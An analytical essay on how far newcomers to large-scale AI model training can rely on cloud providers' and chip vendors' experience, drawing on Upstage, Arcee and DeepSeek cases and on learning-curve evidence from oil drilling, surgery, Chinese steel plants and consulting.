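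A customer with some skill can supply part of the information the provider can't see. *TSGuard* (2025), which proposes a diagnostic assistant for cloud customers, argues that providers get more precise reports when customers investigate first, even if the fault turns out to be the provider's. If a beginner reports only that "training is slow", the support engineer has to begin the diagnosis from scratch.

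### What stays with the buyer

The division of work changes from one layer of operating experience to the next.

| Layer | Seller alone | Seller and customer together | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the cluster | Wiring, drivers and tests before delivery | Storage and network problems at full size | Choosing a model that fits the cluster and schedule |
| Keeping machines healthy | Replacing broken machines | Confirming slow machines; choosing the checkpoint interval | Making sure a restart restores everything |
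| Making training fast | Network repairs and standard software | Grouping machines; faults in both code and hardware | Errors in confidential code |
| Judging the run | Alarms set to the customer's rules | Ruling out hardware as the cause of a strange loss | Stability, data and evaluation |

Sellers can prevent many failures at the bottom layer. Dong and colleagues found that more than 73% of failed jobs failed during startup, which suggested the machines were already faulty when the customer received them. Checking machines before delivery cut restarts in Alibaba's own project by 84%.

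At the top layer, an operator may miss even a problem that affects the whole model. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, describes a case where the loss was about 0.3 lower than the developers expected. Their software had placed repeated copies of a document next to one another and then shuffled only the files, so the models kept seeing text they had just read. An operator watching for a rising loss would have seen nothing wrong. The developers caught the fault because they knew roughly what the loss should be.

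*Plumbline* (2026) lists 61 problems in training language models, 32 of which raised no error. In one of these, the software combined the corrections for some parameters twice, making them eight times too large. In another, a restarted job did not restore the optimiser's step count. The job kept training, so an operator's records would show a successful recovery.

If a customer keeps changing the program during the run, as Wan and colleagues describe at ByteDance, it can't remove all such faults before handing the job to an operator, because each change can introduce a new one.

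Solar Open also depended on decisions that only Upstage could make. Like Arcee's Trinity Large, it was a mixture-of-experts model, so its router could send too many tokens to some experts and too few to others. Upstage tested ways to balance the load on a 10-billion-parameter prototype. A common method worked in the later layers but left the early ones badly unbalanced, so Upstage added a penalty for uneven use. Its suppliers could keep the prototype running, but Upstage had to decide what to test and whether the result would hold in a model ten times as large.

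Upstage's choice of data was just as specific to its aims. Only 1.1 trillion of the 19.7 trillion tokens were general Korean text, so Upstage had models write more and became stricter about quality as training went on. It checked progress against GLM-4.5-Base, a model of similar size trained on 23 trillion tokens. Solar Open matched it on English tests after about 11 trillion tokens but on Korean tests only after almost 18 trillion, so a team that looked only at the English results might have stopped too early.

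Specialist companies can sell some of this judgement, as DatologyAI did when it prepared Arcee's data, but the customer still has to decide what the model is for. Upstage drew on its own earlier decisions about data when it built its next model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes how the company cut a pool of 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion by favouring good and rare material. Only about 2.3% of the new model's parameters started from values in the old one, so the company's knowledge of data was probably more useful to it than the old model itself.

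### Chips that nobody knows yet

Upstage began using B200s so soon after their release that nobody could have had years of experience with them. Triton, a free tool that turns training code into instructions for GPUs, didn't yet support the version of Nvidia's software that the cluster used, so Upstage's engineers patched Triton by hand. They also had to change how the program calculated attention, the step in which a model relates words to one another, before PyTorch could compile the code into a faster form.

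Nvidia knew the chip best, and Lablup thanks the company's Korean engineers for diagnosing driver problems. But a chip maker can't quickly repair all the software that other organisations maintain. Later PyTorch updates fixed the compatibility problems and supported a faster 8-bit number format. Together, these changes made training 11.3% faster. Upstage still used that format for only part of the calculation, because in August 2025 it was hard to make full 8-bit training run quickly on B200s.

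Nobody yet knew the warning signs of failure either. Lablup searched 751 metrics for signs that preceded ten GPU failures and found none that was consistently useful. Machine 71 failed twice in a similar way, but the strongest signals were different each time. Nvidia tells operators they can ignore memory errors that the hardware corrects by itself. However, one GPU on machine 124 corrected 254 such errors in 55 days without reporting a failure, and then the machine could no longer detect the GPU. Lablup now recommends watching for a rapid increase in corrected errors, but a single GPU is weak evidence for a general rule.

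A newcomer can avoid some of this trouble by waiting a few months for free fixes or by renting older chips. Older chips may not be much slower at first, because Upstage's B200s were only 25% faster than its earlier H200s before it tuned its software.

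## How far down the learning curve does bought experience take a newcomer?

Even a small share of a seller's experience can spare a newcomer much of a beginner's extra costs, but only in work where that experience transfers. In other work, the newcomer still starts at the top of the learning curve. Evidence from other industries suggests that once the seller leaves, a buyer can lose much of what it gained unless its own staff learned the work.

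### A simple model

A newcomer's effective experience is its own plus the part of the seller's that works for it:

effective experience = own experience + transfer rate × seller's experience

The transfer rate is the fraction of the seller's experience that counts as the buyer's own. At a rate of 5%, the experience of a seller that has done a job 100 times is equivalent to five repetitions by the buyer. Effective experience, which includes these five repetitions, replaces n in the learning curve.

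Suppose the newcomer is on its first run, the seller has done 100, and both are on an 80% curve. Without help, the newcomer's cost is 100^0.32, or 4.4, times the seller's. At a 5% transfer rate, its effective experience is 6 runs, and its cost falls to (100/6)^0.32, or about 2.5, times the seller's. The last column of the table assumes that no experience transfers for half the work, measured by the seller's costs.

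| Transfer rate | Effective experience | Cost if all the work transfers | Cost if only half transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 5% | 6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 26 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 101 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

"Cost" here means only wasted machine time and repairs. If waste adds 5% to the seller's bill for a run, it adds 22% to the bill of a newcomer without help and about 8% to the bill of a newcomer with a 25% transfer rate. Trinity Large, Arcee's biggest model, needed about $6.5 million of machine time at $4 per GPU-hour. At those rates of waste, help would save a newcomer about $900,000 on a run of that size, so a buyer that wants only to save money on that run should pay no more than that.

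A newcomer gains the most from the first few repetitions. A transfer rate of 5% closes more than half the gap between the newcomer and the seller, and raising the rate to 25% closes only about another quarter of the gap. A buyer may therefore gain a lot even if the seller passes on very little of what it knows.

When experience doesn't transfer for half the work, that half costs the newcomer 4.4 times what it costs the seller. If experience transfers at a 25% rate for the rest, the half without transfer makes up three-quarters of the newcomer's total cost. Even perfect transfer for the rest would only lower the total from 3.0 to 2.7 times the seller's. A second run with the same help would lower it to 2.5 times, because the newcomer's own practice counts in both halves.

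An 80% curve is probably too steep for work that depends mostly on machines. On a 90% curve, a newcomer without help would have twice the seller's costs, and a 25% transfer rate would reduce them to 1.2 times the seller's. The savings are smaller than on an 80% curve, but transferring the first 5% of the seller's experience still closes almost half the gap.

The transfer rate is the least well-supported input. None of the newcomers described so far has published the figures needed to estimate it, so the best evidence comes from industries with longer records.

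### Which skill travels with the seller?

Oil drilling divides the work between customer and contractor much as managed AI training does. An oil company chooses where to drill, designs the well and writes the drilling procedure. It hires a drilling company to provide a rig and a crew that may work for a different oil company the next month. *Learning by Drilling* (Kellogg, 2009) used this arrangement to separate what a crew learns in general from what it learns about a particular oil company.

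Kellogg matched Texas's official well records with weekly reports from a drill-bit maker's sales staff. This gave him 19,059 wells, drilled between 1991 and 2005 by 1,339 rigs for 704 producers. For each well, he counted how many weeks the rig had worked for that producer in the previous two years and how many weeks it had worked for other producers. He then estimated how each kind of experience affected drilling time, allowing for the depth of the well and for lasting differences among oilfields, producers and rigs.

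A rig that worked for one producer for a year cut its drilling time by about 10%, compared with 3.9% for a rig that kept changing producers. On the average well, which took 23 days, having worked together saved an extra 0.88 of a day, or about $9,700 in rig rental.

The effect hardly changed when Kellogg compared the later wells of each pair of producer and rig with that pair's earlier ones, which suggests that it didn't arise just because better-suited pairs stayed together. Producers also seldom seemed to drop a rig to get a better one. When a pairing ended, the producer had usually run out of wells to drill, and it hired another rig within four weeks only 12.8% of the time.

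One version of Kellogg's equation adds the two kinds of experience together, as the model above does, which allows a rough estimate of the transfer rate. It gives a weight of 0.928 to time with the current producer and 0.072 to time with others, so a week with another producer was worth about 8% of a week with the current one. At that rate, the newcomer in the model would have 2.2 times the seller's costs. The estimate is compatible with a transfer rate anywhere from zero to about 30%. Another version of the equation, which combines the two kinds of experience differently, fitted Kellogg's data somewhat better.

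The people who learned to work together were mainly the producer's representative on the rig and the rig's foreman. Kellogg's industry contacts told him that such pairs solved problems like a pipe stuck in the well faster, especially if they had faced similar trouble before. Crew members stayed with a rig for about a year on average, but foremen often stayed much longer. This suggests that for a customer of an AI training service, getting the same engineers back may matter more than getting the same company. Prime Intellect ran all three Trinity models, and some of what its engineers learned on the two small ones was probably about Arcee's code and staff, which would be of little use to Prime Intellect's next customer.

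Some of the skill was also specific to the oilfield. Kellogg estimated that a rig that spent a year with one producer in one field became 10% faster. If it then changed producers, it was only 3% faster than a rig with no experience, and if it changed fields instead, 4% faster. These figures are less certain than the others, because the effects of the different kinds of experience could not be separated in a stricter comparison. Similarly, when an engineer moves to a new GPU cluster with the same customer, some of what they learned on the old cluster may no longer help.

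Surgeons who work at several hospitals have the same difficulty as the drilling crews. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons as an example of freelancers, whose skills people often assume are portable. They found that a surgeon's results depended more on experience at the particular hospital than on experience in general. The surgeon works with different nurses, equipment and routines at each hospital.

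*Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, another study of surgeons, covers 71 heart and chest surgeons and more than 6,500 operations in the ten years after a major new procedure arrived. Practice at the procedure itself improved results more than practice at related ones, but its benefits were also harder to carry to another hospital. If engineers are like surgeons in this respect, someone who has already trained a very sparse model on B300s is the right person to hire for the next such run, but may still perform worse at first without the old cluster, tools and colleagues.

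The chemical industry gives a more encouraging example. Specialised engineering firms design plants for one chemical company after another, so a newcomer can order a plant without developing the process itself. In *Division of Labor and the Transmission of Growth*, Arora, Fosfuri and Gambardella (1997) examined investments in chemical plants in developing countries during the 1980s and estimated that one more specialised supplier of a given process would have raised expected investment in those countries by $100 million to $200 million. The increase was greater for mature processes and in larger countries.

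Arora and colleagues attribute this to demand in rich countries. Large chemical producers there gave the specialists enough business to support them, and the specialists could then sell the same skill to followers abroad. A later version of the study, *Specialized technology suppliers, international spillovers and investment*, describes the followers' benefit as easier access to technology and lower investment costs. AI clouds have grown in a similar way. CoreWeave developed its tools while serving most of the leading developers and can now rent the same kind of cluster to a start-up, so the leaders have helped to pay for the experience that newcomers buy.

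The chemical evidence covers whether companies invested, not how well their plants ran or whether their staff could have built the next one. It still suggests that transfer rates differ between the layers of operating experience. An engineering firm can put much of what it knows into a plant's design before the customer switches it on, and a cloud provider can do the same with a cluster's wiring, drivers and health checks. A drilling crew has to deal with surprises alongside the customer, which is more like finding out why a particular training program is slow. The transfer rate could therefore be well above Kellogg's 8% for building a cluster and well below it for judging a run.

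### What does the buyer keep?

A high transfer rate during the contract doesn't guarantee that the buyer will know anything when it ends. The clearest evidence comes from Chinese steelmaking. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union agreed to supply China with entire factories, partly on credit, and experts to train the staff. In July 1960, after the two governments fell out, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew the experts and stopped the deliveries.

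In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) followed 304 steel plants in this programme. By the time of the break, 98 had received both Soviet machinery and training, 91 had received only the machinery, and 115 had received neither and were still using old Chinese equipment. What each plant received had depended more on fires at Soviet factories, railway accidents and interpreters who were slow to learn Chinese than on any judgement of the plant's promise. Giorcelli and Li found that the three groups had looked alike and followed similar trends beforehand, so they could treat the later differences as effects of the transfers.

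The plants that received only Soviet machinery pulled ahead of those that received nothing for about six years. Their lead then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant. The plants that also received training did better than those with machinery alone. Their output and productivity were about 20% higher within 20 years and about 50% higher after 40.

The trained plants kept their lead because their engineers could improve production as well as run the Soviet machinery. During the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little contact with foreign industry, only these plants increased their output of high-quality steel, developed new processes and installed modern equipment as the Soviet machinery became obsolete. Plants that had received the machinery without the training upgraded no more than plants that had received neither.

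Three blast-furnace plants show the difference on a small scale. Planners meant all three to copy the same plant in Volgograd. Baotou received its furnace and a visit from the experts, while Tangshan received only the furnace. A fire destroyed Taiyuan's furnace before it left the Soviet Union. An American specialist named Clark, who visited in the early 1960s, found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan he saw workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking", with many flaws and an enormous amount of scrap.

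These results come from reports that plants filed in a command economy, where managers had reason to exaggerate. Giorcelli and Li argue that the reports were for internal use, that others in the industry checked them, and that steel customers would have noticed false quantities. Giorcelli and Li also checked the results against separate records of the equipment each plant installed.

A team that rents GPUs is in a weaker position than the plants in Tangshan, which kept their furnaces. When the rental ends, the team keeps the trained model, its own code and whatever its staff have learned. The staff also have less time to learn. The Soviet experts were supposed to stay for an average of three years and gave engineers a long course of instruction, while Arcee's whole project took six months and was meant to produce a model.

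Practices learned from consultants don't always last. In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) went back to a group of Indian weaving firms nine years after a trial in which consultants had introduced better management practices in randomly chosen plants. The plants had dropped about half the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the comparison plants.

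When Bloom and colleagues asked why the practices had lapsed, two of the most common answers were that managers had left and that directors had too little time. A buyer of AI training help should expect both problems. If two engineers worked closely with the cloud company and one leaves, half the skill may go too. Many of the weaving practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. A buyer is more likely to keep the skill if several people learn each task and then work on different projects.

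Some of what looks like forgetting may come from losing a partner. In Kellogg's drilling records, a well drilled a year ago added only 44% as much to a producer's experience as one drilled yesterday, although he couldn't rule out zero forgetting. He suggests that producers may have lost part of the benefit because they changed rigs, not because their own staff forgot.

Producers kept the skills they used themselves. On the average well, a producer's own experience of the oilfield saved 6.4% of the drilling time, more than its experience with the specific rig did, even though its staff never operated the drill. Some of this knowledge also helped in the producer's other fields. By analogy, a team that designs its own model and watches its own loss curve while someone else repairs the machines should get better at design and monitoring but learn much less about repairs.

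### What does the buyer need to know already?

Buyers also differ in how much they can absorb. Economists use the term absorptive capacity for the prior skill a company needs to use and keep outside knowledge. The Soviet experts seem to have expected their trainees to have little of it, since they gave engineers classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as lectures on organisation, technology and planning. Supervisors studied statistics, quality control and managing workers.

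Absorptive capacity matters less when the seller does the work. For example, a hot spare can replace a failed machine even if the customer doesn't know why it failed. It matters more when the two sides have to solve a problem together, because the customer must describe the fault, provide the right measurements and recognise a sensible explanation. It matters most if the customer wants to do the work alone next time.

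In the model, less skilled buyers would have lower transfer rates. Suppose that, with the same seller, a complete beginner has a rate of 5% and a team that has done ten runs has a rate of 25%. The beginner's cost falls from 4.4 times the seller's to 2.5 times, and the experienced team's falls from 2.1 times to 1.4. The beginner still saves more than twice as much, because the little it absorbs replaces the most expensive part of the curve. Low absorptive capacity is a poor reason for a newcomer not to buy help. But the beginner would be wise to hire a few people who have done the work before, as Reflection did, because a higher transfer rate would save it even more.

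A buyer needs some skill even to choose a seller. It has to know that a cluster can pass a short test and still fail in a long run, or that an availability guarantee for single machines is a poor guide to how reliably a job that needs 64 of them will run. A team without that knowledge could pay a high price to an operator that has much less experience than it claims.

### Dependence on one seller

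Buyers and sellers who gain experience together are more likely to keep working together. In drilling, producers generally hired rigs for one well at a time but kept rehiring the same ones. Kellogg looked at cases where a producer had two rigs in the same county and let one go. If one rig had worked for the producer for a year and the other for a month, the producer let the second go first about 64% of the time. A rig's total experience with all producers made no difference to which one was let go.

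Staying with the same partner makes sense because switching destroys the experience the two share. That experience also gives them something to bargain over at each contract renewal. A cloud company that knows a customer's training program well can charge more than a new provider could, by up to the cost of teaching the new provider the same things. The customer has some bargaining power too, because the cloud company can't use its knowledge of that program with anyone else.

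Software also makes it harder to leave a provider. A team that rewrites its training code for Nvidia's toolkit to use Amazon's checkpointless recovery would need a new recovery system if it moved to a cloud without that feature. Using two clouds from the start would reduce the risk of being stranded by either, but the team would have to pay for two groups of engineers to learn its program, and each group would see fewer of its faults.

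China's steel programme shows how badly dependence can end. China had only one supplier of the machinery, and the Soviet Union often ignored its complaints about late deliveries. Moving equipment between projects was impractical because each plant copied a particular Soviet one, and each group of experts had learned to operate only particular machines. When the experts left in 1960, they took their technical documents with them. A Western embargo then kept China from finding another supplier until at least 1978. (American equipment makers pulled their engineers out of Chinese chip plants in a similar way in 2022.)

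A seller can also create dependence by keeping the most important step to itself. Giorcelli and Li recount that India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, visited a Chinese steel plant and was impressed to find Chinese experts running the whole process. He complained that in India, the British and Americans never let Indians manage the most important parts of their plants. A managed training service can have the same effect unintentionally. Customers pay for its software to replace a broken machine before their staff have seen the fault, but this means the staff learn nothing from the fault.

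### Renting first and learning meanwhile

A newcomer that wants to become independent could still benefit from starting with a managed service. Learning by running jobs alone is expensive, and a failed first run may use up the money for a second. With help, the newcomer is more likely to finish a run and can start to practise the parts of the job that the seller doesn't do.

Suppose a newcomer does three runs, with half the work untransferable and a 25% transfer rate in the other half. In the model, its total waste over the three runs is 7.8 times the seller's waste in one run if it has the seller's help, and 11 times if it works alone.

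If the newcomer then does a fourth run without the seller, the run costs 2.8 times the seller's cost, provided its staff took a full part in all the earlier work. If they left the transferable half entirely to the seller, the run costs 3.6 times as much as the seller's, because they are still beginners at that half. Keeping the seller would cost 2.2 times as much, before its fee. So even a newcomer that has learned everything it could from three runs would save money by continuing to rent, and would need another reason to stop, such as fear of losing its supplier.

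The calculation assumes that staff who work beside the seller learn as much as they would alone. They may learn less, because the seller's engineers will naturally take over when something urgent breaks, or more, because someone can tell them what a fault means. The Soviet programme relied on deliberate teaching as well as shared work. It also required the outgoing shift to inspect the machines thoroughly and hand them over in good order so that the next could begin at once, a habit simple enough to copy anywhere.

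A buyer can write such teaching into the contract. The contract could require the seller to explain each serious fault, let the buyer's engineers take turns on call, and hand over logs and diagnostic scripts. The buyer could also run a small cluster of its own alongside the rented one. These measures make the first run slower and probably more expensive, so they suit a national project that plans several models better than a start-up that may have money for only one.

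Spain may have followed this path in engineering consulting. Álvaro-Mora's *Developing Organizational Capabilities through Foreign Aid and Foreign Direct Investment* describes how a Spanish industry emerged between 1953 and 1975, built on American technology and know-how. Consulting engineers sell mainly knowledge, so Spain's case suggests that a country can import such a skill and later sell it. But that took about two decades, far longer than a generation of AI chips lasts.

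### Where the comparison with AI training is weak

Steel plants could use the same kind of furnace for 20 years, so the lessons their engineers learned stayed useful. AI hardware changes much faster. Upstage, which had used H200s, moved to B200s in 2025, and within months Arcee was struggling with B300s. Each change makes some of the seller's experience obsolete. The Soviet experts had a similar problem, because the blast furnaces they were sending to China were so new that the experts had to learn to operate them before they could teach anyone.

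New hardware also narrows the gap between buyer and seller. If only a tenth of the seller's 100 runs still counts on a new chip, a newcomer without help has 2.1 times the seller's costs instead of 4.4 times, though both waste more than they would on a familiar chip. A buyer therefore has least to gain from a seller's experience just after a new chip appears, when the buyer may feel most in need of help. The exception is experience that doesn't depend on the chip, such as the habit of suspecting a single slow machine.

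The small number of cases is a worse problem. Kellogg had data on more than 19,000 wells and could compare the same rig's work for different producers, and the same producer's work with different rigs. Only a few newcomers to AI training have described their runs in any detail, so nobody can separate the effect of the seller from that of the buyer's own staff. No one has randomly assigned training services to start-ups either, as Bloom and colleagues did with consultants for weaving plants.

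Kellogg's 10% is also a share of total drilling time, much of which a crew spends cutting rock at a speed that practice can't change much. The model's learning curve covers only waste, so its percentages should be larger. A slow well still reaches its target depth, whereas a badly judged training run may have to restart from the beginning. Arcee lost about $2 million in ten days to collapsed experts, roughly twice what the 25% transfer rate would have saved it under the assumptions above.

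Even with more data, researchers would have to agree on what one unit of experience is. Kellogg's estimate of producers' learning rate was about twice as high when he counted their experience in wells as when he counted it in days of drilling. He preferred to count producers' experience in wells, because they learn something about the rock from each one, and rig crews' experience in weeks, because crews improve by repeating the same tasks.

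The choice of unit for measuring experience could matter more in AI training. Meta gained as much experience from its largest Llama 3 model as Upstage and its suppliers did from Solar Open if we count runs, but 18 times as much if we count recorded faults. On an 80% learning curve, that gap in faults would have given Upstage's suppliers about 2.5 times Meta's costs. The best unit probably differs by layer, with faults the better measure of experience in keeping machines healthy and completed runs the better measure of experience in judging runs. A cloud company could therefore have 100 times a newcomer's experience in one layer and less than the newcomer's in another.

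## What did vendor engineers do for DeepSeek?

Engineers from two chip makers, Nvidia and Huawei, have reportedly helped the Chinese developer DeepSeek with training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia chips in 2024. In 2025 it reportedly couldn't complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. The contrast suggests that a vendor's help doesn't make up for a chip that isn't ready, but public evidence doesn't show how much either company's engineers contributed.

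### Moolenaar's letter

On 28 January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about records the committee had obtained from Nvidia. He claimed that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train much more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He also quoted an internal Nvidia report that V3 had needed only 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In his view, this support had undermined American export controls.

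Moolenaar didn't attach the records, so readers can't check which engineers worked on V3, for how long or on what. A Reuters report in The Standard adds only that the records cover Nvidia's activities in 2024.

Both of Moolenaar's quotations about efficiency also appear word for word in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek's version begins "our optimized co-design" and refers to how DeepSeek's staff fitted the model and training software to the chips they had. Nvidia's employees may have copied the phrases from that report into their own. In that case, the quotations show that Nvidia was impressed by the result, but not that it helped produce it.

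Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) attributes the phrase "co-design" to Nvidia. But DeepSeek also presents V3 as an example of hardware-software co-design in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), which recommends changes to future chips.

Moolenaar may have seen stronger evidence than he quoted, such as emails or notes of meetings. He also had a reason to stress Nvidia's role, because he was asking Lutnick for the strictest possible enforcement of a new rule on exports of the H200, a more powerful chip.

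By Moolenaar's own account, DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist at the time, and Nvidia treated it as "a legitimate commercial partner deserving of standard technical support". If the support really was standard, other large customers could have expected something similar.

Nvidia told the committee that it worked with DeepSeek partly to improve its own products. It also proposed selling DeepSeek's model to businesses as a ready-to-run package, and it has used R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, to write code for its GPUs.

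Nvidia publicly responded to the letter's claim that China's army uses DeepSeek's models, saying that China has more than enough chips of its own for military purposes. In the statement as Reuters quoted it, the company neither confirmed nor denied that its engineers had made V3's training more efficient.

### DeepSeek's account of its engineering

DeepSeek describes V3 as the work of its own engineers. They wrote the training software, HAI-LLM, "from the ground up" and used it on 2,048 H800s. Like Arcee's Trinity Large, V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 GPUs in eight machines, so tokens constantly travelled between machines.

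All this traffic would have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek's engineers therefore wrote a schedule, called DualPipe, that moves the data for one part of a batch while the GPUs work on another. They reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU for moving data and wrote some of the instructions in PTX, Nvidia's low-level programming language.

DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the cluster. Links between GPUs in the same machine were about 3.2 times as fast as links between machines, so DeepSeek allowed each token to go to experts in at most four machines. A token could cross to a machine once and then reach several experts there over the faster links.

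DeepSeek took a bigger risk with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but could in theory double the speed of the main calculations. Its engineers found that when an H800 adds up the products of 8-bit numbers, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In one test the error reached nearly 2%. They fixed this by moving the partial sums to more precise units on the chip after every 128 products. DeepSeek cites Nvidia's software as an example of a training tool that still used the less precise method by default. This suggests that DeepSeek's staff worked out the fix themselves, though Nvidia's engineers could have helped them understand the fault.

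DeepSeek tested the 8-bit method on models with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on roughly a trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in an otherwise identical 16-bit run. A cruder version of the method made a 16-billion-parameter model diverge in a run of about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek found this problem on a small model rather than while training V3, and it says it never had to roll V3 back to an earlier checkpoint.

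The report lists DeepSeek's contributors but doesn't thank any vendor. This is only weak evidence that Nvidia did little, because DeepSeek doesn't thank Huawei for helping with its later V4 model either, although Huawei has publicly described working on V4.

### How much could Nvidia have added?

Moolenaar treats V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours as a sign of unusual efficiency. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this figure with the 30.84 million that Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model, about 11 times as many. It attributes much of V3's success to the model's design and the use of low-precision numbers.

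V3 was cheap to train mainly because its design needed less arithmetic, and an outside engineer who only made the machines faster couldn't have brought about that saving. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, Llama therefore needed about 11 times as much arithmetic, and a GPU did about the same amount per hour in both runs.

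DeepSeek still did well to match Meta's hourly rate, because its chips had slower links and sparse models are harder to run quickly. Using 8-bit numbers helped DeepSeek match that rate, and Nvidia's engineers could have helped too.

Even if Nvidia's engineers doubled V3's training speed, which is a generous assumption, DeepSeek could have trained it without them in about 5.6 million GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumes, the extra 2.8 million hours would have cost $5.6 million, and training would have taken nearly four months instead of two. V3 would still have used less than a fifth of Llama's GPU time. Nvidia's help would have mattered more if DeepSeek couldn't have made 8-bit training work without it, but nobody has published evidence of that.

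### Huawei's engineers and the failed runs

The Huawei case comes from an August 2025 *Financial Times* report. According to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs*, three people told the newspaper that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of R1. DeepSeek tried to train R2, R1's planned successor, on these chips and had persistent technical problems. Huawei sent a team to work on site, but DeepSeek never completed a successful run. It went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips for inference (running finished models).

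The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that the problems pushed back R2's launch from May. Neither article gives the cluster's size or the point at which the runs failed, so at least three explanations are plausible.

The chips and their software may not have been ready. The *Financial Times*' sources said that Ascend chips were less stable than Nvidia's, exchanged data more slowly and had worse software. Instability alone could have stopped DeepSeek, because visiting engineers can speed up restarts after a failure but can't redesign the chip. If Huawei's chips had failed ten times as often as Nanos and colleagues assume for a strong operator, a job on 2,048 of them would have stopped every 73 minutes. With hourly checkpoints, even a strong operator would have lost 55 minutes each time, or about three-quarters of the run.

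Huawei's engineers may also have had too little relevant experience to share. Nvidia's had worked on clusters such as Meta's, with 16,000 GPUs. Huawei's had some experience, since the company has its own Pangu models. But Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that Huawei had no frontier lab to prove that its chips could train or run frontier models. In the model of bought experience, a seller that has done four comparable runs adds the equivalent of only one run to the buyer's experience at a 25% transfer rate. Sending more engineers wouldn't have helped much if none of them had seen the problem before.

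A third possibility is that DeepSeek's methods were too specific to Nvidia's chips. Its PTX instructions don't work on an Ascend chip, and it limited each token to four machines because of the speeds of Nvidia's links. The Decoder points out that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, had no built-in support for the 8-bit format. If DeepSeek used that chip for R2, it would have had to give up much of the speed it had gained on V3 or find another way to get it. The team's experience in the work it did best could have been of little use on the new chip.

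All three explanations fit the reported facts, and more than one may be true. DeepSeek could have narrowed them down by training a simple model on the same cluster with Huawei's standard software. If that run had succeeded, DeepSeek's methods would have been the likely cause of the trouble. If it had failed, the likely cause would have been the chips or Huawei's software. The Decoder quotes Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who attributed the trouble to "growing pains" and expected Huawei to catch up eventually.

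### Which chips trained V4?

DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its next major model, on 24 April 2026. Huawei said DeepSeek had used its chips for some of the training (The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*). AI Proem's *Part 2* explains that this claim covered only part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of two versions, and that DeepSeek didn't disclose which chips it had used.

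DeepSeek trained Flash, which uses 13 billion parameters per token, on 32 trillion tokens, and the larger V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion, on 33 trillion. By the six-operations rule, Flash accounts for about a fifth of the arithmetic in the two pretraining runs. Even if Ascend chips did all of Flash's pretraining, other chips would have done most of the combined work, because Huawei would presumably have claimed more if Ascend chips had also pretrained V4-Pro.

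An unnamed official in the Trump administration has said that DeepSeek trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite export controls. How the official knew is unclear, but DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), offers some indirect support for the use of Nvidia chips. It describes parts of the training code in terms of the processing units on Nvidia's GPUs, and DeepSeek's engineers checked new code against versions written by hand for Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek could still have moved some of the training to Huawei's Ascend chips.

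V4's design is also less tied to one cluster than V3's was. DeepSeek removed the limit on how many machines a token could reach. It divided the experts into small groups so the chips could work on one group while exchanging data for the next, which allows slower links without slowing the model. The engineers tested this method on Nvidia and Ascend chips and reported that it made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. Slow links had been one of the complaints about Ascend in 2025, so the change may have helped Huawei, but DeepSeek doesn't give that as its reason.

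V4 also had a problem at the top layer of operating experience. The loss kept jumping, and returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only until the next jump. DeepSeek's engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the router seemed to make these values worse. They stopped updating the router in step with the rest of the model and suppressed the extreme values directly. These changes worked, though DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why. DeepSeek had trained V3 without a rollback, but it still had more to learn about judging a run when it trained a larger model with a new design.

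### Training on Ascend since then

The most detailed evidence of large-model training on Ascend concerns post-training, in which developers adapt a finished base model. In June 2026 a group led by Huawei said it had post-trained V4-Pro, adjusting all 1.6 trillion parameters. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes to the Shenzhen government the claim that the group used a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. That government had an interest in a local company's success.

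*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical paper, supports part of this claim. It covers post-training of both V4 models on Ascend, but the researchers tested the full process on Flash and used the V4-Pro job to measure improvements to individual calculations. They also report that the training software ran stably, an improvement on the failures of 2025.

Post-training is usually a much easier test of a cluster than pretraining. V3's post-training took only 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 0.2%. A cluster that fails every few hours could finish a job of that size and still be unsuitable for a two-month run. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) reported at the time that Chinese chip makers had succeeded with inference but were still struggling with training.

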